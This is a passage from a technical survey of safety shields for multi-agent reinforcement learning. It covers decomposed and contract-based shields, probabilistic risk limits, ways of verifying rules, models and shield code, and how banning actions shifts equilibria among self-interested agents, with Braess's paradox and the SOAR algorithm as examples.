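Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and the merged shield splits when the agents move apart. The method computes each shield by solving a small game while the agents are running, so it never has to work through the whole state space. But if all the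 agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield.

On grid maps with four agents, factored and dynamic shields both prevented every collision, and agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. Xiao and colleagues then tested 4, 8 and 12 agents in a continuous space with momentum, where they could not have computed factored shields in advance. They compared dynamic shields against two alternatives, penalties and *control barrier functions*, a method from control theory that keeps a measure of distance from danger above zero.

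With 12 agents and the MADDPG learning algorithm, the penalised agents averaged 38.2 collisions in a task where they had to spread out and 43.5 in one with an adversary. Agents with dynamic shields or barrier functions had none. The shielded agents earned slightly more reward than those with barrier functions (−129 against −138, and 21 against 18), but the gaps were no larger than the reported spread between runs. With four agents, barrier functions did slightly better.

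A dynamic shield gives a weaker safety guarantee than a factored shield because it looks only k steps ahead. With a lookahead of one step, it would miss the delayed crash in the cart example. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof of safety at every step, which relies on the shield recomputing before its k steps run out. But recomputing helps only if a safe action still exists, and Brorholt and colleagues conclude that these shields do not guarantee safety indefinitely. A designer could guarantee indefinite safety for a particular system by showing that k steps are always enough to escape danger.

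In another version, a neural network learns the model from experience, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Xiao and colleagues trained the network on 300,000 samples and removed the agents' ability to brake. As the number of agents grew from four to eight, the safety rate, measured over time steps, fell by at most 5% and stayed above 90%. The rates of penalised agents fell by 10% and 20% in the two tasks. The learned model therefore improves on penalties but falls well short of a hard guarantee. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model can build up over several steps, and that they did not analyse how the computing time grows.

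### Dividing a finished central shield

Melcer and colleagues wanted shields that need no communication once the agents are running. Their method starts with a finished central shield and turns it into one mask per agent, handling each situation separately.

1. Pick any safe joint action and give each agent its part of it.
2. Take one further action for one agent and list all the new combinations it would make possible.
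3. Add the action if every combination is safe and every agent could still work out the shield's next state from what it observes. Otherwise reject it.
4. Repeat for the remaining actions and agents.

Step 1 alone would be safe, but it would leave the agents no choices to learn from. In the two-agent example, the method might start from (0, 0). If it processes agent 1 first, it adds action 1 to that agent's mask, because (1, 0) is safe. It must then leave action 1 out of agent 2's mask, because adding it would permit the unsafe (1, 1). Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. The method doesn't use reward to choose which agent gets it, and if it processes agent 2 first, the team can no longer reach its best outcome.

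The resulting masks are as safe as the central shield over any number of future steps. They are guaranteed to be maximally permissive only if the central shield already let each agent choose independently and had no ambiguity about its next state. In the experiments, agents with separate shields performed about as well as agents with a central one and never violated the safety rule. A later poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one with momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

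This solves the communication problem but not the problem of size, because someone still has to compute the central shield first. The method also needs a model and a safety specification. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis try to learn the shield without either, for cooperative agents that observe everything. The safety proof from the previous section does not apply to a learned shield, because the proof assumes a given model and specification.

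### Promises in a fixed order

In the line of cars from the previous section, a middle car has no shield of its own because it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. Brorholt and colleagues solve this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique for verifying large programs piece by piece. Each part of the system guarantees something, assuming that certain other parts keep their guarantees.

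The designer numbers the cars from back to front. Car 1, at the back, guarantees to keep a safe distance from car 2, and its shield can ensure this because no car is behind it. The designer then computes the shield for car 2 on the assumption that car 1 keeps its guarantee. This rules out car 2 being hit from behind, so a shield for car 2 now exists. The same step works for each car further forward. In general, an agent may rely only on agents with lower numbers.

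Without a fixed order, the designer could easily compute each mask in the two-agent example by assuming that the other agent plays 0. Both masks would then permit 1, and the agents could play the unsafe pair. With a fixed order, the designer relies only on guarantees that are already established. Later shields cannot undo these guarantees, because a shield only removes possible behaviour.

Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, so its shield is small. Computing the separate shields took 3 seconds in the case where the central shield took 78 minutes, and 6.5 seconds with the full 200-metre limit. Because the cars are alike, Brorholt and colleagues reused the same shield for every controlled car in a line of ten. The cars do not communicate while driving, and the safety guarantee is absolute. Of the methods in this section, this one does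 the most to solve both the size and communication problems.

A second test used a chemical plant with ten storage units and more than a billion joint actions. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply consumers must never run dry. One of those two cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier cannot meet the highest possible demand. The designers therefore required that no unit ever run dry, which is stricter than the original rule but easy to divide. Computing the shields took less than a second.

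In the line of cars, the shields also made learning easier. Because the shields keep a car from being hit from behind, it depends only on the cars ahead, so Brorholt and colleagues could train the cars one at a time from the front. They trained the cars to minimise the total distance between them. Cars trained this way reached a total of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that acted at random. A single policy that chose the actions of all nine cars hardly improved on random behaviour.

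They also trained unshielded cars with a standard algorithm, MAPPO, and a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. These cars often had costs above 100,000, mostly because of the penalties. The best unshielded policy had a cost of 16,854, lower than any shielded one, because its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. In the chemical plant, shielded agents trained one at a time had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents.

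The method requires the designer to find the guarantees, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". It also fails when two agents each need a guarantee from the other, because neither guarantee can be established first.

### Promises that support each other

Adalat and colleagues allow such mutual promises. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a *contract*. To avoid the mistake described above, they check the whole contract at once, using an extension of the procedure for finding a winning region.

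1. Turn each promise into a monitor that reports when an agent has broken it beyond repair.
2. Combine the states of the environment with the states of all the monitors, and remove every combined state in which an agent has broken its promise.
3. Remove every state in which the designer cannot give each agent a non-empty mask such that all combinations of permitted actions stay among the remaining states. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
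4. Accept the contract if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the shared safety rule.

The first three steps ensure that the masks can always satisfy the promises, and the fourth ensures that the promises are enough to enforce the safety rule. The proof uses the same induction as for an ordinary shield, and the guarantee has no exceptions. The agents no longer need to coordinate, because every combination of actions their masks allow has already passed the check.

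In *Pressure Plate*, one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields keep the runner out of the doorways because the holders might leave at any moment, so the team cannot finish. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

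Many contracts may be safe, but some lead to much better team results than others. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of accepted contracts before training starts. During training, a selection algorithm tries each contract for several episodes, then favours those with the highest recent team reward while still testing others occasionally. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the safety guarantee holds throughout. In the two-agent example, the algorithm could learn which agent should have the right of way.

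Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can still reach its best safe result if at least one contract in the library permits the policy that achieves it. They do not prove that the selection algorithm will find this contract or that the agents will learn the policy. A contract with larger masks is not necessarily better, since a stricter one may help the agents coordinate.

They tested the method in six cooperative environments.

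| Environment | Agents | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts accepted | Do ordinary separate shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car Platoon** | 2 | Keep the gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| **Connector** | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| **Flatland** (trains) | 2 | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| **Level-Based Foraging** | 2 | No failed attempt to collect food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
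| **Pressure Plate** | 3 | The runner can always return | 2 | 1 | No |
| **RWARE** (warehouse) | 2 | Do not block a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In the three environments marked "No", masks cannot enforce the rule if they must be safe whatever the other agents do. In the warehouse, for example, the robot in the way and the robot with the shelf sometimes have to choose matching actions in the same step, and neither has an action that is safe regardless of the other's choice. In *Connector*, an agent cannot force a teammate off its reserved route, so only a promise from the teammate can protect the route.

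The comparison covered 15 algorithm variants, each with three runs of a million steps per environment. Eight had no shield, five used ordinary shields, and two used contracts. Three of the unshielded variants were designed to limit violations during training, two of them through Lagrangian methods, which adjust penalties automatically. Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, where such shields existed. Their reward approached that of a shielded learner that controlled all agents centrally, which served as an upper benchmark. Training with contracts took between half an hour and just over an hour, about as long as with ordinary shields.

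Those times exclude the earlier search for contracts, which still scales poorly. Each check covers the states of the whole environment combined with a monitor for every agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. None of the tests had more than three agents. For *Pressure Plate*, the search considered only two contracts, so this test provides little evidence about whether a computer can find good contracts by itself. The method suits small teams that need close coordination. For a long line of similar cars, the ordered guarantees of Brorholt and colleagues require much less computation.

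### When each agent sees only part of the state

Contracts work without communication only if each agent can determine its own mask from what it observes. The 2022 division method also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. A robot that sees only nearby cells does not meet that condition.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case. Their method always stops, but it may report failure even when a suitable set of shields exists. It first chooses safe masks for every state. An agent that cannot tell several states apart may take only the actions that its masks allow in all of them. If there are no such actions, the method fails.

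Whether the division succeeds can depend on which agent has to adapt. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has to adapt without knowing which state it is in, and no shield works. If the designer fixes agent 2's action, agent 1 can adapt and both are safe. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into logic and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for a consistent set of yes-or-no decisions.

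These shields depend only on what an agent observes now. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory. A designer describes the safe behaviour of the whole group, and a program turns this into a separate shield for each agent. Each shield keeps a list of the situations the group could be in, given what its agent has observed so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

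In one extreme example, two agents on a small grid see nothing at all. A shield that reacts only to current observations is useless because the observation never changes. Instead, the designer specifies three successive safe states that take both agents to their targets, and each shield keeps track of the current step. A model checker confirmed that the agents cannot collide, whatever their policies. The shields work like a timetable, so the designer has to solve the problem in advance.

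On larger grids, Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. The table shows results for the least restrictive shield their method can produce, on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles. A *shield failure* means that the shield could not identify any action as safe.

| Agents | Range of view | Collision | Shield failure | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
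| **2** | No shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| **2** | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| **2** | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| **2** | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| **3** | No shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| **3** | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| **3** | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The zeros in the collision column include runs in which the shield failed. After such a failure, a real robot would still have to act, but the guarantee would no longer cover it. A more cautious shield never failed in these tests, but it mostly kept the agents from moving, and two agents reached all targets in only about 5% of runs. Better information helped more than extra caution. With three agents, extending the view from one cell to two cut shield failures from 41.4% to 2.2% and doubled the share of runs in which all agents reached their targets.

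## Checking the rule, the model and the enforcement

Every guarantee so far is a proof about a model, and someone still has to show that the proof applies to a real warehouse. Engineers often call a system "verified" after doing only part of that work. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that systems with this label can still have bugs. For a shielded group of agents, "verified" can refer to four separate checks, and the cart from the earlier sections can fail any one of them while passing the other three.

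| Question | How the cart can fail | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the rule say what people meant?** | The rule forbids only crashes, so the cart parks in front of a fire exit | Specification error |
| **Does the model cover what can really happen?** | The floor is wet and the cart slides | Model error |
| **Does the shield enforce the rule in the model?** | The shield's table permits speed 2 at a gap of 2 | Enforcement error (in the design) |
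| **Does the running code match the shield?** | The table is right, but the program reads the wrong row | Enforcement error (in the code) |

### Testing the rule

Designers cannot prove that a rule matches what people want, because nobody has written down what people want in a form a computer could compare with the rule. They can still test the rule as they would test a program, by collecting concrete scenarios, asking people to mark each one as acceptable or not, and checking whether the rule allows the acceptable ones and forbids the rest. The cart's rule passes this test for a crash but fails it for the fire exit. Rules can also be too strict. For example, "never two robots in one cell" forbids a robot from carrying a broken one to the repair bay.

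Once the rule is formal, a computer can also list behaviour that the shield would permit, such as waiting forever, and people can judge whether they meant to allow it. If no shield exists, either the rule demands too much or the model gives the environment too much freedom. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) deals with how to find the cause.

Just writing the formal version often exposes mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at the AI company Anthropic had an AI model translate some of the company's software into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, which Tolmach and Klaus attribute to the need to spell out assumptions.

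But scenarios cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a formal statement can be weaker than it sounds. The 2026 blog post *log who watches the watchers* looks at what "verified as correct" means for lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems concerns compressing data and then decompressing the result. A theorem that this returns the original data would also hold for a program that compressed nothing.

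Oura and colleagues recommend writing rules in temporal logic, whose operators ("always", "until", "eventually") resemble ordinary language. That makes a rule easier to review, but a readable rule can still be incomplete. For example, "the gap must always be at least 0" doesn't mention the fire exit.

### Covering everything that can happen

Real positions are continuous, while the procedure for computing a shield needs finitely many states. Designers therefore group real states into cells, which gives an *abstraction* of the system. To preserve safety, the abstraction must keep every possible successor. If x is a real state, [x] its cell, and x′ any state that may follow x under action a, then

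[x′] ∈ Post([x], a).

Every real run then has a counterpart in the model. If the designer also counts any cell containing an unsafe state as unsafe, a shield that works in the model will also work in reality.

Coarse cells make the shield more cautious than necessary. Suppose the cart measures its gap in metres, moves 1 or 2 metres per step depending on its speed, and may slip by up to 10 centimetres whenever it moves. To use speed 2 safely, it needs room for one step at that speed and one at speed 1 before it stops, or 2.1 + 1.1 = 3.2 metres. With cells one metre long, the shield requires 5 metres, because at every step it must allow for the cart being at the near edge of its cell. With cells of 10 centimetres, it requires exactly 3.2 metres, but there are ten times as many positions for one cart and a thousand times as many combinations of positions for three.

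The inclusion above depends on the physical floor as well as the mathematics. The designer can prove that the model allows for 10 centimetres of slip, but has to take measurements to find out whether the cart ever slips by 20.

### Shields that accept some risk

A designer can use the probabilistic shield from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* where an absolute shield would forbid almost every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues build the probabilistic shield in four steps.

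1. Watch the other agents in small test environments and count how often they make each move in each kind of situation.
2. Turn the counts into probabilities and add them to the model.
3. For each state s and action a, compute v(s, a), the probability of an unsafe event if the agent takes a and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
4. Permit a only if δ · v(s, a) is no greater than the risk of the safest action in s. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1.

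If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a 1% risk, the shield permits actions with up to a 2% risk. Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always remains, but the shield also permits actions with up to an 80% risk when the safest action has a 40% risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forklift that shares a warehouse with other vehicles. When they shielded the eight crossings nearest the exit, the share of successful training runs rose from 16% to 71%. In *Pac-Man*, shielding raised the win rate from 4% to 84% against one opponent, but against four opponents the learner never won, with or without a shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep the learner from being surrounded.

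The counts in step 1 are a weakness for groups of learning agents, because the shield relies on the other agents to keep behaving as they did when the designer watched them. If they learn, the moving target problem returns. The computation also treats the risk of hitting one agent as independent of the risk of hitting another, which is doubtful when agents crowd together or coordinate.

A limit on the risk of each step also says little about the risk over a lifetime. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

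1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If ten agents each carry this risk independently, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99%. If failures at different steps are not independent, the chance for one agent over 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the failures coincide, to 100%. To keep that chance to 0.1%, the designer would need a limit of about one in a million per step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a three-step system. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each of the two earlier steps, the agent may take an optional 10% risk. Either option alone raises the risk ahead from 10% to 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits both. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If the overall limit is 20%, the agent may take only one of the two optional risks,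 so a shield has to track whether the agent has already taken one.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield, even one with memory, is both safe and maximally permissive. In an example like those they use, a robot goes left or right at a fork with equal probability. On either side it can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one side meets the limit, whichever side it is. But if the shield permits both such policies, it also permits one that is reckless on both sides and always crashes, because when the robot is on the left, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the right. The union of all safe shields gave the least restrictive supervisor in the absolute case, but under a limit like this, that union may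 be unsafe.

Their alternative is a shield that cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. A system may have many such shields, and the designer has to choose among them, just as someone has to decide which robot gets the right of way. They build their shields from recorded behaviour and recheck the total risk before each addition. In a test where a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, a shield with a per-step limit left a 47.9% chance of failure, against a target of 1%. One of the new shields met the target and permitted 79% of the agent's choices, only slightly more than the 77% under an absolute shield. For a delivery drone with a 20% limit, the gain was much larger, from 21% to 66%. All these results assume that the designer knows every probability in the model exactly.

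### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A supervisor can check the model while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer's *justified speculative control* (2018) derives such checks from a safety proof. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the form of the statement to be proved:

P → [{ctrl; plant}*] Q.

Here *ctrl* is the set of control choices and *plant* is the physical motion that follows. If the system starts in condition P, Q holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. The proof yields two run-time checks. A *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers the proposed action, so it works as a shield. A *model monitor* tests whether the motion that followed was one that *plant* allows. For example, if the cart is 4 cells from the obstacle and chooses speed 2, the model predicts a gap of 2, so a measured gap of 1 sets off the model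 monitor's alarm.

The system then needs a fallback plan that does not rely on the failed model. For a train, the obvious fallback is to brake. The *Simplex architecture*, an older design from control engineering, pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple, trusted one. A switch hands over to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. In justified speculative control, the learner instead drops its usual objective and searches for a way back to states that the model describes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on that framework, notes that tools for generating monitors require the user to specify a fallback case by case.

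A model monitor can raise the alarm only after something unexpected has happened. In the earlier wet-floor example, where the cart slides from a gap of 3 to a gap of 0, the alarm sounds too late to prevent the crash. From a gap of 4, the cart could still have slowed down and stopped. The designer has to leave enough room to avoid a crash after the first unexpected event. A long period without alarms shows only that the model fits what has happened so far.

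With several agents, the fallback must also preserve the guarantees that other agents rely on. In the *Pressure Plate* task from the previous section, if a robot's fallback is to freeze on its plate, the door stays open for the runner. If the fallback is to return to a charging station, the robot may trap the runner on the other side.

### Shields built from learned models

When no model is available, a method described by Oura and colleagues can learn the winning region by trial and error, with a negative reward for unsafe states. With probability 1, it converges to the same supervisor that would be computed from a known model, but this is a long-run result and gives no assurance after any particular number of trials. The method also learns about unsafe states by reaching them, so it should be trained in a simulator.

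*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead starts from an initial shield and expands it. It uses one batch of data to choose a larger candidate safe set and a separate batch to test it. If the candidate fails, the old shield stays in place. The test needs separate data because a set chosen for looking safe in one sample tends to look safer in that sample than it is.

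Such a test gives a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 independent test steps produce no violation, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below 0.1%. That still allows up to a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps, as calculated above. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million steps without a violation.

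These figures also assume that the test steps resemble the steps the system will take later. The 2026 method further assumes that the environment is a *linear MDP*, in which transition probabilities are a linear function of known features. Both assumptions are hard to defend when other learning agents make up much of the environment, because their behaviour changes after the test. A supervisor could collect new data whenever the agents change, but the guarantee would always be based on their earlier behaviour.

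Sensors add uncertainty even when the model is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy readings by making an action less likely the more dangerous it appears. The robot in the earlier example enters the aisle with probability 0.6, waits with 0.3 and backs away with 0.1. If its sensor gives an 80% chance that another robot is coming, the shield multiplies the probability of entering by 0.2 and rescales, which leaves a 23% chance that the robot enters. The risk of a collision falls from 48% to about 18%, which is a large improvement, but the shield still allows the robot to enter.

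### Checking the shield and its code

A shield can be wrong even if the procedure that computed it is correct, because designers also compress shields, edit them by hand or combine several. *Model checking* can catch the resulting mistakes by exploring every state that the shielded system can reach in the model. If someone entered a minimum gap of 2 for speed 2 in the cart's table, a model checker would find the path from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and then to a crash.

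Yang and Yoshida checked their two blind agents with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM computed the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure over all possible agent policies, and all four were zero. However, PRISM uses the designer's model, so it cannot detect errors in that model.

The last thing to check is the program that runs the shield. Engineers can write a *machine-checked proof* that a program has some property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense.

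Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. It started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude instead proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Keles puts the output at a billion lines of proof code. Nobody could review that much, but reviewers can concentrate on the statements being proved, the model of the computer and the checker.

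The proofs cover the 239 entry points that the tests used, and they assume a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Because they concern compiled code, they don't depend on the *compiler*, which translates source code into machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working on compiled programs and announces a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86 processors.

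None of these programs was a shield, but the results suggest that proofs about a shield's code are now practical. The core of many shields is a table and a routine that looks up the current state, which is simpler than many software libraries. The designer would need to prove that, for every state, the routine returns exactly the actions in the table, because a routine that never crashes could still return the wrong list. The libraries in Anthropic's project ran as single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, while a supervisor for many agents may have to handle several requests at once. Even a correct routine cannot restrict an agent that can send commands to its motors without going through it.

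### Is a short list of prohibitions enough?

A critic could say that shields only replace one difficult task with another, since the designer no longer has to describe good behaviour in a reward but must describe every kind of behaviour to forbid. Tolmach and Klaus make a similar point about software in general. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the main drawback of their method is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

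They also give the best reply, that simple means may be enough to enforce safety even when the learner is complex. The specification for their water tank has two limits and a rule about how often the valve may switch. A reward that produced good control would have to balance all of these against each other. Designers can also check each prohibition separately, although they have to consider all of them together to see whether they make a task impossible. If the designer forgets a prohibition, the others still hold, whereas a mistake in a reward can distort everything the agent does. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) notes that formal methods usually treat the AI system as a black box that might act adversarially, so the list of prohibitions does not have to anticipate the agent's reasons.

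This reply is convincing for collisions and overflowing tanks, where the harm is a physical state that a sensor can detect. It is much weaker when harm depends on context. Two bidding programs may together keep prices high even though each bid would be acceptable on its own, so no single bid belongs on a list of forbidden actions. An office assistant that deletes files may be doing its job or destroying evidence. A rule that separates such cases needs more and more exceptions, until it is about as long as a description of good behaviour. If the designer uses a trained classifier instead, the guarantee again depends on statistical assumptions.

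The reply also does not apply to social welfare, because the value of forbidding an action there depends on how self-interested agents would behave once they can no longer take it.

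## How forbidding an action changes what self-interested agents do

When a supervisor forbids an action, self-interested agents choose again from the remaining actions, and each new choice can change what is best for the others. Forbidding a single action can therefore move the group to a different equilibrium, which may be better or worse than the old one. By contrast, once a shield has made a system safe, forbidding more actions keeps it safe, as long as every agent still has an allowed action.

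### Braess's paradox

In *Braess's paradox*, closing a road shortens everyone's journey. Dietrich Braess described it in 1968, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a simple version. Many drivers travel from s to t, through either v or w. Each route has a wide road, which always takes one hour, and a narrow road, which takes x hours if a share x of all drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the route through v and last on the route through w. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each journey takes 1.5 hours.

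Now the city opens a link from v to w that takes no time. A driver can use it to take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. While the others still split evenly, this trip takes half an hour on each narrow road, or one hour in total, so drivers switch to it. Once all of them have switched, each narrow road takes a full hour and everyone needs 2 hours. No driver can do better by switching back alone, because the old routes now take 2 hours as well. If a supervisor closes the link, the journey drops back to 1.5 hours for everyone.

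Oesterle's thesis cites a proof that the paradox also occurs with high probability in large random networks, if the amount of traffic and the density of roads are right.

### A game with three actions

Oesterle and Sharon translate the paradox into a game for two players with three actions each. Each cell lists what player 1 earns, then what player 2 earns.

| | 2 plays a | 2 plays b | 2 plays c |
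|---|---|---|---|
| **1 plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **1 plays b** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **1 plays c** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each player's best action is b, whatever the other does, so both play b and earn 1 each. If the supervisor forbids b, the equilibria become (a, c) and (c, a), where each player earns 2. If both choose the same remaining action, they earn nothing.

The players gain from the ban only if they choose different actions. If each picks a or c with equal probability, each earns 1 on average, the same as before the ban, and neither can earn more by changing these probabilities alone. Oesterle and Sharon consider only equilibria without randomisation, so their analysis excludes this one.

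They call what remains after a ban a *restricted game*. Take a game G in which all players have the same set of actions A, and let u(a) be the social welfare of a joint action a. A uniform restriction is a subset R of A. The restricted game G|R has the same players and utilities, but everyone must choose from R. The value of R is the welfare of its worst equilibrium:

S(R) = min { u(a) : a is a Nash equilibrium of G|R }.

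In the three-action game, S is 2 without a ban and 4 when b is forbidden.

### What a useful ban must remove

A ban can raise S only if it removes an action that some player uses in the current worst equilibrium. If all of those actions remain available, that equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because no player could gain by switching to another action before the ban, and the ban only reduces the actions they can switch to. The worst equilibrium after the ban can therefore be no better than the old one. If several equilibria tie for worst, the ban must eliminate all of them.

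Breaking the worst equilibrium is not enough to improve welfare, though, as a market with two producers shows. In this example, which Oesterle and Sharon take from the economist Cournot, each firm chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂. The price is 120 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 12 to make, so firm 1 earns

q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂).

If the other firm produces q₂, a firm's best reply is to produce 54 − q₂/2. Both firms are playing their best reply when each produces 36. The price is then 48, and each firm earns a profit of 1,296.

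Suppose the supervisor forbids only quantities between 35 and 37. This removes the old equilibrium, but one firm moves up to 37 and the other down to 35. Total output and total profit stay the same, but one firm now earns more than the other.

A cap of 27 works much better. When its rival makes 27, each firm would prefer to make 40.5, but the cap limits it to 27. The price rises to 66, and each firm's profit rises 12.5% to 1,458. According to the paper's appendix, the supervisor only needs to forbid quantities between 27 and 54, a quarter of all possible quantities, rather than everything above 27. A firm that made exactly 54 while its rival made 27 would also earn 1,458, so in practice the ban should extend slightly past 54 so that jumping over it lowers the firm's profit.

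The welfare measure excludes the buyers because they are not players in this game. Like a cartel, the restriction raises the price they pay from 48 to 66 and cuts the number of units they get from 72 to 54. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 1,134, while the two firms together gain 324. A supervisor that maximises the welfare of the agents it oversees can easily harm people outside the system, and nothing in the definition of S would reveal that harm.

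### Searching for the best restriction

Oesterle and Sharon use the argument about worst equilibria to build a search algorithm called SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor). It works on games where an action is a single number from an interval, such as a quantity or a speed.

1. Start with all actions allowed and find the worst equilibrium.
2. For each action that a player uses in that equilibrium, create a new candidate restriction by cutting out a small interval around the action, reaching ε to either side.
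3. Find the worst equilibrium of each new candidate and repeat step 2 from there, skipping any candidate that has come up before.
4. When no allowed actions are left to cut, return the candidate whose worst equilibrium had the highest welfare.

Step 2 narrows the search. There are infinitely many possible restrictions, but SOAR skips any restriction that leaves the current worst equilibrium intact, because it cannot be an improvement.

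For a small enough ε, SOAR provably finds an optimal restriction if every restricted game has an equilibrium and some procedure, called an oracle, can find the worst one. Oesterle and Sharon tested SOAR on markets of various sizes and on a version of Braess's paradox in which two players each divide a flow of traffic between routes. The results came close to the theoretical optimum in both games, including the 12.5% gain in the market. The number of candidates could in principle grow exponentially with the range of actions, but in the market it grew only with the square of the range. With quantities from 0 to 10 and an ε of 0.1, SOAR computed 912 equilibria.

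The supervisor must know every agent's utilities before it starts, whereas a shield does not. This is the hardest requirement to meet for agents whose behaviour nobody can specify in advance. Oesterle and Sharon suggest that a supervisor could infer unknown utilities from what the agents do, but they leave this to future work. They also note that reinforcement learners do not always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which case S may be the wrong thing to maximise.

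In a large system, choosing what to forbid is hard even with full knowledge. Roughgarden shows that Braess's paradox can be arbitrarily severe in networks with nonlinear travel times. For every even number n, there is a network with n junctions in which closing n/2 − 1 roads makes all journeys n/2 times faster. But Oesterle reports that Roughgarden also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee travel times within a factor smaller than n/2 of the best achievable, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. When all traffic has the same start and destination, closing roads cannot improve travel times by more than this factor, so no efficient method has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving every road open.

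This result concerns the hardest networks, and a planner with five roads can try all 32 combinations of open and closed roads. The possible savings are also smaller when travel times grow linearly with traffic. Roughgarden shows that selfish drivers' average travel time is then at most 4/3 of the best possible, so no closure can cut their average time by more than a quarter. Closing the link in the example above saves exactly that much.

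The best closure can also change with the traffic. Oesterle's thesis combines two Braess networks that share some of their roads.

| Who is driving | All roads open | One road closed | Two roads closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone between the first pair of places** | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| **Everyone between the second pair** | 25 | 26 | 24 |

The numbers are travel times at equilibrium. Closing one road helps drivers between the first pair and slows those between the second, while closing two roads does the opposite. No permanent closure is right for both pairs, so the supervisor has to watch who is travelling and adapt.

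### When a ban makes the group worse off

Oesterle also gives a game that is meant to show a ban backfiring.

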